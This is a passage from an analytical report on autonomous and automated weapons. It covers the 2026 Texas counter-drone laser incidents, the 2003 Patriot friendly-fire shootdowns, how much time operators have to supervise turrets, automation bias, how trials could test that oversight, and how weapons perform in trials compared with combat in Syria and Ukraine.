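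It isn't clear what the units tried. An Army official described "processing on feeds from multiple types of UAS" (drones), which could mean video from cameras aboard American drones, possibly pointed at the ground, or data about incoming drones. The rest of the Army's description concerns spotting incoming drones from weapons, but a trial of one use would be little evidence about the other.

### A balloon and a friendly drone in Texas

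Two incidents in February 2026 are the clearest recent examples of counter-drone crews apparently attacking the wrong thing. Both involved a high-energy laser near the Mexican border in Texas.

In the first case, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a LOCUST laser borrowed from the Army near Fort Bliss. An unnamed official told NPR that the agency had fired at a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). Two sources confirmed to ABC News that the laser had shot down an object, and one said it was a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026). *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) also reports that the object was a balloon.

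Other accounts differ. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. A congressional aide quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026) mentioned four suspected cartel drones that CBP had reportedly shot down that month. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a cartel drone for the subsequent closure of El Paso's airspace and announced that "the threat has been neutralized". The balloon account is the best supported, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

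If the object was a balloon, a person or a system failed at the easiest of the three tasks. A mylar balloon's metallic coating reflects radar well, and from far enough away the balloon is just a bright dot. But it has no rotors and drifts with the wind. Comparing an object's speed and direction with the wind's is a simple check that could identify many balloons, although on a calm day, telling a balloon from a hovering drone would take a closer look.

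The second incident was near Fort Hancock, about 80 km from El Paso. The military used a laser on what a joint government statement called a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The drone belonged to CBP. Accounts differ on whether this happened on February 25 or 26, but Versprille's *Pentagon laser shoots down Customs Border Patrol drone in Texas* reports that the aviation regulator heard about it on Wednesday the 25th.

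This time the crew correctly identified the target as a drone but didn't recognise that it was friendly. The Defense Department didn't realise that CBP was flying it, according to Versprille. An official quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said that the CBP operators had not told the laser unit they were launching. A phone call could have prevented the accident, while a sharper camera might well have made no difference.

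Poor coordination is therefore the main explanation for the second incident, but perhaps not the only one. The crew also judged the drone to be threatening, and the government hasn't explained why. If the crew treated every unknown drone in that airspace as hostile, the fault lay mostly in that rule and the missing flight information. If they saw something that looked like a weapon, they also misidentified what they saw.

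Neither incident is direct evidence about autonomous recognition, because public accounts don't describe what the laser's software displayed or how the crews reached their decisions. Still, a trial in which every drone in the sky is a target would not have revealed either mistake. To check for such mistakes, testers could release balloons and have another agency launch a drone without warning the crew.

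A third problem was coordination with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which worried about the laser's effect on passing aircraft. *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general in March to investigate the incidents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026), the FAA and the Pentagon later found that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". That finding is about passenger safety and doesn't show that crews will choose the right targets.

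The military has since used the laser more. CBS News (2026) reports that it shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks from August 25, in regular coordination with the FAA. The report gives no figure for friendly drones or harmless objects that the crews considered and left alone, so the 11 shootdowns don't show the false alarm rate.

### Do human gunners make fewer mistakes?

The common criticism that machines can't tell targets from everything else is too strong for drones and birds, but much closer to the truth for combatants and civilians in a crowded street. Ramos, the former Army Ranger, makes a good case for keeping humans in charge in that setting.

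Defenders of autonomy point out that humans make terrible mistakes too. The troops in Jordan reportedly mistook an enemy drone for a friendly one, and Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003. An American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021, cited in Lawfare, killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. So an army shouldn't require a weapon to be perfect before considering it. But human error doesn't show that software errs less often, and the army still has to measure both error rates.

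Human mistakes are also getting harder to separate from software mistakes. Lawfare describes what appears to have been an American strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026, which killed at least 175 people and led to speculation that an AI model had played a part. If software suggests a wrong target and an officer approves it, counting the mistake only as human error would make the software look more accurate than it is.

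No public trial seems to directly compare a weapon's recogniser with human gunners. The Army's work on Aided Target Recognition comes closest. The Express Tribune reports that, according to an engineer on the project, even master gunners, the Army's certified air-defence specialists, struggled to track several incoming drones without AI. This is believable, since a person can look closely at only one object at a time. But tracking several drones is a different skill from telling a drone from a bird, and the engineer gave no scores for the gunners or the software.

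A fair comparison of gunners and software would not be expensive. Testers could show both the same 1,000 recordings, with the same time limit and a realistic share of targets, then repeat the test with gunners who can see the software's labels. The Department of Defense guidebook already lists human performance standards as a way to evaluate results.

The testers should record whether the software, the gunners or both mislabeled each clip, because totals don't show how often their errors overlap. Suppose the software mislabels 20 clips and the gunners 30. If 15 of those clips are the same, the software alone fails on 5 and the gunners alone on 15. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If none are the same, the split is 20 to 30, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. In the second case, though, the gunners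 and the software could catch many of each other's errors.

Autonomous turrets would be less safe than human gunners even if both had the same error rate, because turrets with the same software may all make the same mistake, while gunners make different ones. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one turret can use it against all of them until engineers update the software.

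## Can an operator supervise the weapon in the time available?

An operator watching one approaching drone may have more than ten seconds to decide whether a turret should shoot it down. If five drones arrive together, the operator may have less than a second for each. Operators with more time can still make the wrong decision. In 2003 an American missile crew had about a minute to decide and shot down a British jet.

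### Approval, veto or limits set in advance

An army can involve a person in a weapon's use in three main ways. An operator can approve each shot, which makes the use semi-autonomous. An operator can watch the weapon and veto its mistakes, which makes it operator-supervised. Or a commander can set the area, time and type of target beforehand and let the weapon work within those limits, perhaps with nobody watching.

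| Arrangement | What the person has to do | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Judge each target before the shot | The weapon holds fire and the drone gets through |
| Veto | Keep watching and stop a wrong engagement in time | The weapon fires at whatever the software chose |
| Advance limits | Predict what will enter the area while the weapon is on | The weapon fires at anything that fits the limits |

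An operator needs quick judgement to approve attacks, sustained attention to veto them, and foresight to set limits in advance. Sustaining attention is hard because a good weapon leaves the operator with almost nothing to do for hours.

Suppose three friendly drones an hour pass a turret that mistakes 2 percent of them for hostile ones. If the commander switches it on for two hours, the expected number of mistaken engagements is 3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. Switching it on for only the 20 minutes when the commander expects an attack reduces that number to 0.02. This sixfold reduction requires no change to the software, but the shorter period only helps if the attack comes when expected.

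### A time budget

Suppose a drone flies towards a turret at 40 metres a second. The turret detects it at 800 metres and must destroy it before it comes within 100 metres. The drone covers those 700 metres in 17.5 seconds. If tracking takes 3 seconds and aiming and firing take 2, the operator has 12.5 seconds to judge the target. That is enough time to study the video, check a list of friendly flights and perhaps ask someone over the radio.

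If five drones arrive together, the turret may be able to track them all at once, but it has to shoot them one at a time, which takes 10 seconds. That leaves the operator 4.5 seconds for judgement, or 0.9 seconds per drone. Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, so the operator has at most about 0.65 seconds to think about each drone.

A design that lets the operator judge the second drone while the gun is shooting the first raises the time for each to 2.5 seconds. If the operator needs 3 seconds to judge a drone properly, a turret that waits for each approval can stop two drones, one that shoots while the operator judges the next drone can stop four, and one that needs no approval can stop seven.

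A veto doesn't give the operator any more time. The gun in this example finishes with one drone every 2 seconds, while the operator needs 3 seconds to check each. If the operator checks the drones in the order the gun shoots them, every veto comes too late. An operator who started with the last drone and worked forward could check three of the seven before the gun reached them.

Earlier detection gives the operator more time but a less detailed image. If the turret detected the five drones at 1,600 metres, the operator would gain 20 seconds, or 4 seconds per drone. But with the camera described earlier, a drone 30 centimetres wide would span only about 2 pixels at that distance. The operator could use the extra time to check flight lists and radio calls, but not to recognise a drone by its shape.

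### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that an operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with the system for more than 35 years.

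Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard's radar detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because crews couldn't direct each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile quickly enough. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. Afterwards, the Army relied more on the automatic mode while giving crews less training and assigning less experienced people to them.

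Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on their screen showed it heading straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew fired, and both airmen died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

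Several things had gone wrong before the crew had to decide:

- The computer's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending jet fitted them.
- The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The aircraft could also have identified itself with an unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded.
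- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The British board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been very dangerous if the label had been correct, so the false label also put the crew under pressure to act.

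It isn't entirely clear whether a person ordered this shot or only failed to stop it. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile. Whether the crew believed the label matters more than the mode, since people who trusted it would probably have approved the shot anyway.

**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado incident, Patriot units began to keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing and allowed commanders to take a second look. On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. A command centre accepted the report. A second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident",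 according to the US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

In Hawley's account, the officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no Iraqi missile, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. While searching for a missile, the interceptor's seeker detected an F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

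The second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because similar radars can share an error.

There was very little time to call the missiles back once they were in the air. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to White's father, they destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command decided against any discipline, though it found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command had also found no negligence in the Tornado case, in which the crew fired in "perceived self-defense"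 and within the rules.

### What the investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. A largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

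Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, although two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. Real targets were scarce, as they were for the turret at the quiet depot, so two mistakes made up a large share of the engagements.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and a fix for the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises. The British inquiry's recommendations included closer airspace coordination between planners and operators. The head of RAF Strike Command added an identification check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

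The US Army reached similar conclusions. An early briefing recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Here "autonomous" means a battery that fights without a proper link to its headquarters, not one whose software selects targets. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) recounts that an Army board later criticised training based on rote drills and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

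The Army then added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It would have helped in the F/A-18 case because bringing a launcher to ready would no longer have fired it. It might not have helped the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down believed a missile was coming at them and could still have consented to the engagement.

Hawley credits the Army with teaching crews to question the system's labels. But he reported in 2017 that incidents of the same kind still happened in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. The test director had already found that the increasingly complex system required more expertise than Army training provided.

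Giving people a larger role doesn't remove the problem either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles, shortly after a real volley of drones and missiles arrived earlier than they expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy relieved the ship's captain the following month.

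### Do operators check what the software tells them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory blamed it for much of what happened in 2003, but avoided blaming the crews too much, writing in Armed Forces Journal that they had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator with this aversion might refuse to let a turret shoot at real attackers.

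Little research has examined either error among soldiers using modern AI, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, describes both as insufficiently tested in military decision software. It suggests that officers might be more prone to automation bias than other people because, for example, they are under pressure to decide quickly and the average officer may not know enough about AI to understand its risks. Those reasons are plausible, but military training might also make people more sceptical. Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show how often a turret operator would miss a wrong label, because an officer using advisory software has more time to decide than a turret operator does.

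A simple experiment could measure both errors for a particular weapon. Suppose operators judge 200 video clips, first without help and then, some weeks later, with the software's labels on the screen. The software is wrong on 20 of the clips. The results might look like this:

| Correct answers | Software right (180 clips) | Software wrong (20 clips) | All 200 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 180 | 0 | 180 |
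| Operators alone | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Operators with labels | 176 | 8 | 184 |

The labels raise the operators' overall score from 85 to 92 percent, so an army could reasonably call the software a success. But the operators now catch only 8 of the software's 20 mistakes, when they could have recognised 17 without help, which is an example of automation bias. They also reject 4 correct labels, which may be a sign of algorithm aversion. A trial that reported only the overall score would not reveal either effect.

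The share of clips with wrong labels also affects the result, because operators can become worse at supervising software as it gets more reliable. In this experiment one label in ten is wrong, which keeps operators suspicious. A sentry whose software is wrong once a week will probably trust it more and catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

### One person and several machines

Adding turrets without adding operators leaves less time for each decision. Suppose one person approves shots for four turrets, each facing one drone on the 17.5-second timetable. The turrets can all fire at once, but the operator must approve the shots one at a time, which leaves about 3.1 seconds for each decision. With ten turrets and ten drones, this falls to 1.25 seconds.

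The operator may also have other work. In the British trial on Salisbury Plain, one person handled three uncrewed vehicles and the threat reports from their software. Army researchers have studied such combinations for years, including in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010). *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) covers an earlier simulator experiment on doing a gunner's job and a robot operator's job at the same time, with automation that sometimes made mistakes.

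When one operator handles both a robot and the gunner's screen, false alarms and missed targets cause different problems. If the software raises many false alarms, the operator keeps leaving the robot to check them and may start to ignore alarms. If it misses targets, the operator has to keep searching the gunner's screen and gives the robot less attention. Testers should therefore try software with each fault and measure performance on both jobs, because an operator can keep up one by neglecting the other.

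An Army engineer said that even master gunners struggle to track several drones without AI. If so, operators facing a mass attack also depend on the software to show them the objects they are supposed to check. They can veto a wrong label, but they may never notice a friendly aircraft that the software has merged with a hostile one.

### How can a trial measure control?

A log of approvals is poor evidence that an operator controls the weapon. If an operator approves 500 targets and refuses none, the software may have been right every time, or the operator may have stopped checking. Testers need to include targets that the operator should refuse.

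The most direct method is to plant false targets. Testers can fly a friendly drone past the turret without warning, or insert a simulated one on the operator's screen, and arrange for the software to label it hostile. The gun must be unable to fire live rounds during these runs, and the operator shouldn't know which runs they are. The testers count wrong vetoes as well as correct ones, because an operator who vetoes everything would get a perfect score on the planted targets.

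To show that operators stop more than 95 percent of mistaken engagements, the army needs them to stop 59 out of 59. Testers might plant only two false targets in each eight-hour shift to keep them surprising, so the trial would need 30 shifts. Several crews could work these shifts in parallel, and they should, because 59 vetoes by one excellent sergeant would show very little about other operators.

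Testers should time the stop command from the moment a mistake becomes visible to the moment the gun is safe. For example, the video might arrive half a second late, the operator might take 1 second to recognise the mistake and 0.3 seconds to press the button, and the signal might take 0.2 seconds to reach the gun. In those 2 seconds, a gun that fires 850 rounds a minute, the rate Bullfrog's maker gives, would fire about 28 rounds. The slowest cases matter more than the average, since an average of 2 seconds could include some delays of 6 seconds.

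Testers also need to record what the operator could see. If the screen never showed that the drone was friendly, the failure lies in the display or the data link, and retraining the operator won't help. The Patriot crew in Kuwait would have failed such a test through no fault of their own. Testers can also pause a simulated attack, blank the screens and ask where the friendly aircraft are, which mode the weapon is in and what it will do next. Asking what "ready" would do might have exposed the misunderstanding that led to White's death.

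Finally, testers need to run these tests on bored operators. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A trial could plant false targets in the first and sixth hours of a shift. If operators vetoed 28 of 30 in the first hour and 21 of 30 in the sixth, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time, and the army would have good reason to shorten the shifts.

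The US Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing recommends different tests depending on the operator's role. When a person approves each action, testers should concentrate on the display. When a person supervises, they should test whether the system raises alerts about anomalies and whether the person responds well to them. When nobody is involved, they should test whether the system stays within the commander's intent. The guidebook also recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. The department's manual on operational testing adds cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include tracking their eyes or heart rates.

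### Which trials have done it?

Published results from recent public trials of armed turrets, interceptors and ground vehicles don't seem to include how many planted false targets the operators vetoed. The accounts of Edda, Bullfrog, Golden Shield and the Fort Knox demonstration describe an operator's role, sometimes vaguely, but include no times for stop commands or results from the end of a long shift. The armies may have measured these things privately.

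Older work comes closer. Scholtz and her colleagues, for example, timed robot operators. Among weapons tests, Patriot's operational tests seem to have gone furthest, because unscripted events in them reproduced the kind of errors that killed people in 2003. But Hawley doesn't say how many of those errors occurred or how often crews avoided them.

### Is a rushed approval real control?

Critics argue that quick approvals provide control in name only. An operator with 0.9 seconds can press a button but can't find out anything that the software doesn't show. Hawley writes that officials have claimed "positive human control" of air defences when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. Quick approvals may also be unfair to operators, who can be blamed for a decision they had no real chance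 to make.

Others, including the US government, argue that people exercise control mainly through planning, settings and rules of engagement. The Tornado inquiry supports this view quite well. The British board identified eight contributory factors, nearly all of which came from earlier decisions or faults, such as the broad criteria, the missing codes and a flight path that did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Tighter criteria would probably have saved the aircraft without requiring the battery's crew to think faster.

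But the same inquiry shows how planning fails. The existing procedure for aircraft with broken transponders was useless to an aircrew who didn't know that theirs was broken. McCarthy, who analysed the accident in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that weapon crews need another way to identify aircraft when the main one fails, and enough control to stop an engagement. Both are ways to cope with events that planners missed. Another such event occurred in Texas in 2026, when a military laser shot down a friendly drone because nobody had told the laser's crew about the flight.

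The critics are right that individual approval would add little against five drones in 17.5 seconds, and Hawley himself accepts that attacks by large numbers of missiles require a high level of automation. Their argument is much weaker for a single drone on a quiet day, when 12.5 seconds is long enough for a phone call. An army could therefore require approval by default and let the turret switch to a veto mode when more drones arrive than the operator can judge. The operator could lose track of which mode the turret is in, as the officer in the F/A-18 case apparently did, so testers would have to stage the switch many times.

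Anyone who relies on planning to control a weapon should also test the planners. Testers could give 20 commanders the same map, flight schedule and intelligence, and ask each to choose a turret's sector, hours and permitted targets. They could then run a week of recorded air traffic through each set of limits and count the friendly drones the turret would have fired at. If the counts ranged from 0 to 15, the turret's safety would depend heavily on which commander set its limits.

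## How does performance in battle compare with performance in trials?

Few of these weapons have published success rates from both trials and combat, so most comparisons are rough. Several systems have done much worse in war than their makers led people to expect. In Syria, operators could control Russia's armed Uran-9 robot over only about a tenth of its stated range. Ukraine's interceptor drones are the main exception. Officials there report success on more than 60 percent of missions, though no public trial of a similar interceptor has produced a hit rate to compare with that figure.

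### What changes at the front

Jamming is probably the biggest difference. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who operated bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan, writes for the Modern War Institute that Ukrainian crews struggle to keep a reliable link to their ground robots and drones, even using satellite, radio, optical fibre and airborne relay. Some of the interference comes from their own side's equipment, which a trial with one robot and one jammer wouldn't reveal.

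The enemy also changes its methods in war, whereas testers usually set the jamming and the types of target in advance so that they can compare runs. An enemy who finds that one frequency no longer works tries another, so a success rate measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. Mud and cold wear out machines that ran well for a two-week trial, and mud on a lens can blind a robot that is otherwise working.

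Trial crews are usually rested and well trained. Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown so fast that many crews are new to them, and a source quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* said most brigades lacked a working specialist unit. Some operators also send robots along the same route repeatedly, which makes them easier to ambush.

In a trial, the maker's engineers can often fix a fault within minutes. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan had to ship broken robots to manufacturers in Massachusetts, Rivero recalls, whereas Ukrainian drone battalions have workshops of ten to twelve people who repair machines in hours. Repair time can matter more than how often a machine breaks. If a robot runs for an average of ten days between breakdowns, a unit with 20 robots will have about 18 working when each repair takes a day, but only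 5 when it takes 30 days.

Sometimes the gap between performance in trials and in battle is mainly due to the trial, because a sponsor who wants good results can choose a clear day, open ground and a target that stands out.

### How small losses compound

To deliver ammunition, a robot has to start, keep its radio link, cross the terrain, avoid enemy drones and unload in the right place. If each of these five steps works 95 percent of the time, and they fail independently, the robot succeeds on 77 percent of its missions (0.95⁵). If each works 85 percent of the time, it succeeds on only 44 percent, so a drop of 10 percentage points at each step lowers the mission success rate by 33 points.

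One very unreliable step can lower the overall success rate just as much. If four steps still work 95 percent of the time each, but the radio link holds on only 54 percent of missions, the overall rate is again 44 percent. The remedy is quite different, so testers need to record which step failed as well as whether the ammunition arrived.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also give too low a figure, because one cause may make several steps fail at once. If heavy jamming ruins all five steps on 15 percent of missions and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 85 percent of the time, and so does the whole mission.

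Public accounts rarely break missions down like this. The main figures are:

| Case | Figure from the field | Who reports it | What counts as success | Range figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 in Syria | Control at 300–500 m | A Russian military institute | Keeping control of the vehicle | None, only a stated range of up to 4 km |
| Ground robots in Ukraine | 1 in 5 arrive in some conditions | One Ukrainian officer | Reaching the destination | None |
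| Interceptor drones in Ukraine | Over 60%, or 68% | Ukrainian officials | Unclear | None |
| Automatic gun turrets in Ukraine | None | – | – | None |
| Anduril's Altius in Ukraine | None for Altius, but 10–15% for many drones under jamming | The maker | Hitting the target | 6 of 6, for a different model |
| Target recognition on Ukrainian drones | 1 km on average | CSIS | Recognising the target | Up to 2 km in the best conditions |

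### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a 12-ton remote-controlled tracked robot with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it in Syria, and A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises his report.

Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle at an average of only 300 to 500 metres. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett et al., 2021) gives the intended distance as up to 4 km, and the American Foreign Policy Council calculates that the vehicle lost up to nine-tenths of its range. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 4 km is a specification, presumably for open ground, and not a trial result from a town. But a vehicle meant for urban fighting should have had a specification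 for towns.

The operators lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two. The short losses add up to at most 17 minutes and the long ones to at most 3 hours, so the two long ones were a much bigger problem. The total matters less the longer the vehicle ran, but Defence Blog doesn't report its running time. The losses could amount to 16 percent of the time if it ran for 20 hours, but less than 2 percent if it ran for 200.

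The gun fired late six times and failed completely once. The sensors could not identify targets more than 2 km away, and one of them often gave false signals. Parts of the suspension kept breaking. The vehicle also had to stop to shoot, because neither the gun nor the sights were stabilised.

Russia should have found several of these faults before sending the Uran-9 to Syria. An afternoon's driving on a range will show whether a gun can fire on the move, and the US Army found a similar weakness in its own robots during an experiment in Colorado. Bendett et al. report that Russia tested the Uran-9 in a "near-combat setting", so it may not have done much fighting in Syria. The case is better evidence that Russia sent the vehicle abroad too early than that a well-tested machine failed in combat.

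Anisimov's account is fairly credible because he worked for the ministry that was buying the Uran-9 and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Russia still accepted the vehicle into service in 2019 and later announced a unit of 20 to study how to use it. Kohanets reports in *From Hype to Humiliation* that there has been no verified combat use in Ukraine. The article comes from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, but its claim would be easy to disprove with a good photograph of a Uran-9 in action there.

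Russia's unarmed Uran-6, which clears mines by remote control, did better in Syria. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) credits this partly to long experience with similar machines, but gives no success rate. Briefly losing the control link also matters less in mine clearing, because the operator can wait and carry on, while a robot cut off for a minute in a gunfight may be destroyed.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

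Ukraine has far more experience with ground robots than anyone had in Syria. Its industry delivered 15,000 of them to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. War on the Rocks reports that the robots had carried out more than 100,000 missions by August 20, 2026, only 2 percent of them in combat roles. Most of the evidence is therefore about carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, usually by remote control, and is of little use for judging robots that drive or shoot by themselves.

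Monthly missions by Ukraine's military robots rose from more than 7,500 in January 2026 to over 14,000 in May, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). The number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230. That is about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so nearly all the growth came from new units. The mission counts don't show whether the robots became more reliable over those months.

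Failure rates are scarcer and come from individuals. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough ground stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. A mission with five steps would fail about that often even if each step worked 72 percent of the time.

Isegoria's *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* quotes a navigator called Eugene, who helped guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 km of exposed ground. The satellite link dropped about every five metres, so the trip took two and a half hours. The robot averaged 19 centimetres a second, less than a third of the speed of DARPA's best robots in the desert two decades earlier. The casualty got through, which Eugene attributed to luck. The 95 percent in the title is his guess about similar missions.

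Nazar, who commands a ground robot unit in a Ukrainian assault battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that many robots perform well in controlled trials and then fail the first time a unit uses them in combat. His opinion deserves some weight because he is a user with no robot to sell, but it is a general judgement. No maker seems to have published a trial success rate to compare with the officer's one in five.

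Robots can fail often and still carry most of the supplies. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, they reportedly handle 70 or 80 percent of front-line logistics, depending on the account. Those figures are the robots' share of the supplies moved, not their success rate. For example, if 500 robots set out and 100 arrive, while soldiers bring another 25 loads of the same size on foot, robots have delivered 80 percent of the loads even though 80 percent of the robots failed.

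An army might still be right to use these robots. War on the Rocks lists hours of human exposure avoided as the main measure of success, ahead of tons delivered or casualties evacuated. By that standard, losing a robot on its way back from a delivery is a setback but doesn't make the mission a failure. A range trial that counted only safe returns as successes would therefore underrate the robot.

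### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Interceptor drones are the best example of a weapon doing well in combat. Ukraine's security council puts their mission success rate above 60 percent in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), and President Zelenskyy gave an average of 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media. It isn't clear whether either figure is a rate per interceptor or per target, and the two can differ a great deal. If a crew sends two interceptors after each attack drone and each has an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, the crew will bring down 84 percent of the attack drones on average.

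One crew claimed a success rate of about 95 percent over ten sorties, with at most one interceptor lost, and said the drones worked even at minus 30 degrees (UNITED24 Media). Nine successes in ten sorties would support only the claim that the true rate is above 61 percent, so this crew may be no better than the national average.

American trials of Merops and Bumblebee provide no figures comparable to these. But combat could well be easier than a demanding trial, since most Shaheds are easier to intercept than the small, turning quadcopters a tester might choose. Ukrainian crews have also practised on thousands of real targets, more than any trial could provide.

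Other percentages are easy to mistake for success rates. In February 2026 Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of Ukraine's air force said that interceptors had reached 30 percent. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes his explanation that interceptors account for every third enemy drone destroyed. This is a share of the drones shot down, so it doesn't count the drones that got through or the interceptors that missed. Air Force Times reported that the share over Kyiv was above 70 percent that month.

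For example, if Russia sends 1,000 drones, Ukraine might shoot down 850, using interceptors for 255 of them after 425 launches. Interceptors then account for 30 percent of the kills (255 of 850) and succeed in 60 percent of launches (255 of 425), while the whole air defence stops 85 percent of the drones (850 of 1,000). Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* confuses the interceptors' share of kills with the national interception rate. The defence minister it quotes said that the interceptors' share of the Shaheds shot down had doubled. The national rate was already far above 50 percent, so it could not have doubled.

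There is much less evidence about automatic gun turrets. The Modern War Institute says Ukraine is testing one, Sky Sentinel, in combat and calls such turrets effective, but doesn't report how many hits, misses or false alarms it has had. Guns do destroy many Shaheds, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) credits truck-mounted machine guns, among other weapons. But soldiers typically aim those guns themselves, so their success isn't evidence about turrets that find their own targets.

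There seems to be no public success rate for interceptor drones or automatic guns in the 2026 war with Iran. The public evidence so far is about demand. By late April, Gulf countries wanted Ukrainian interceptors, according to Ukrainian officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

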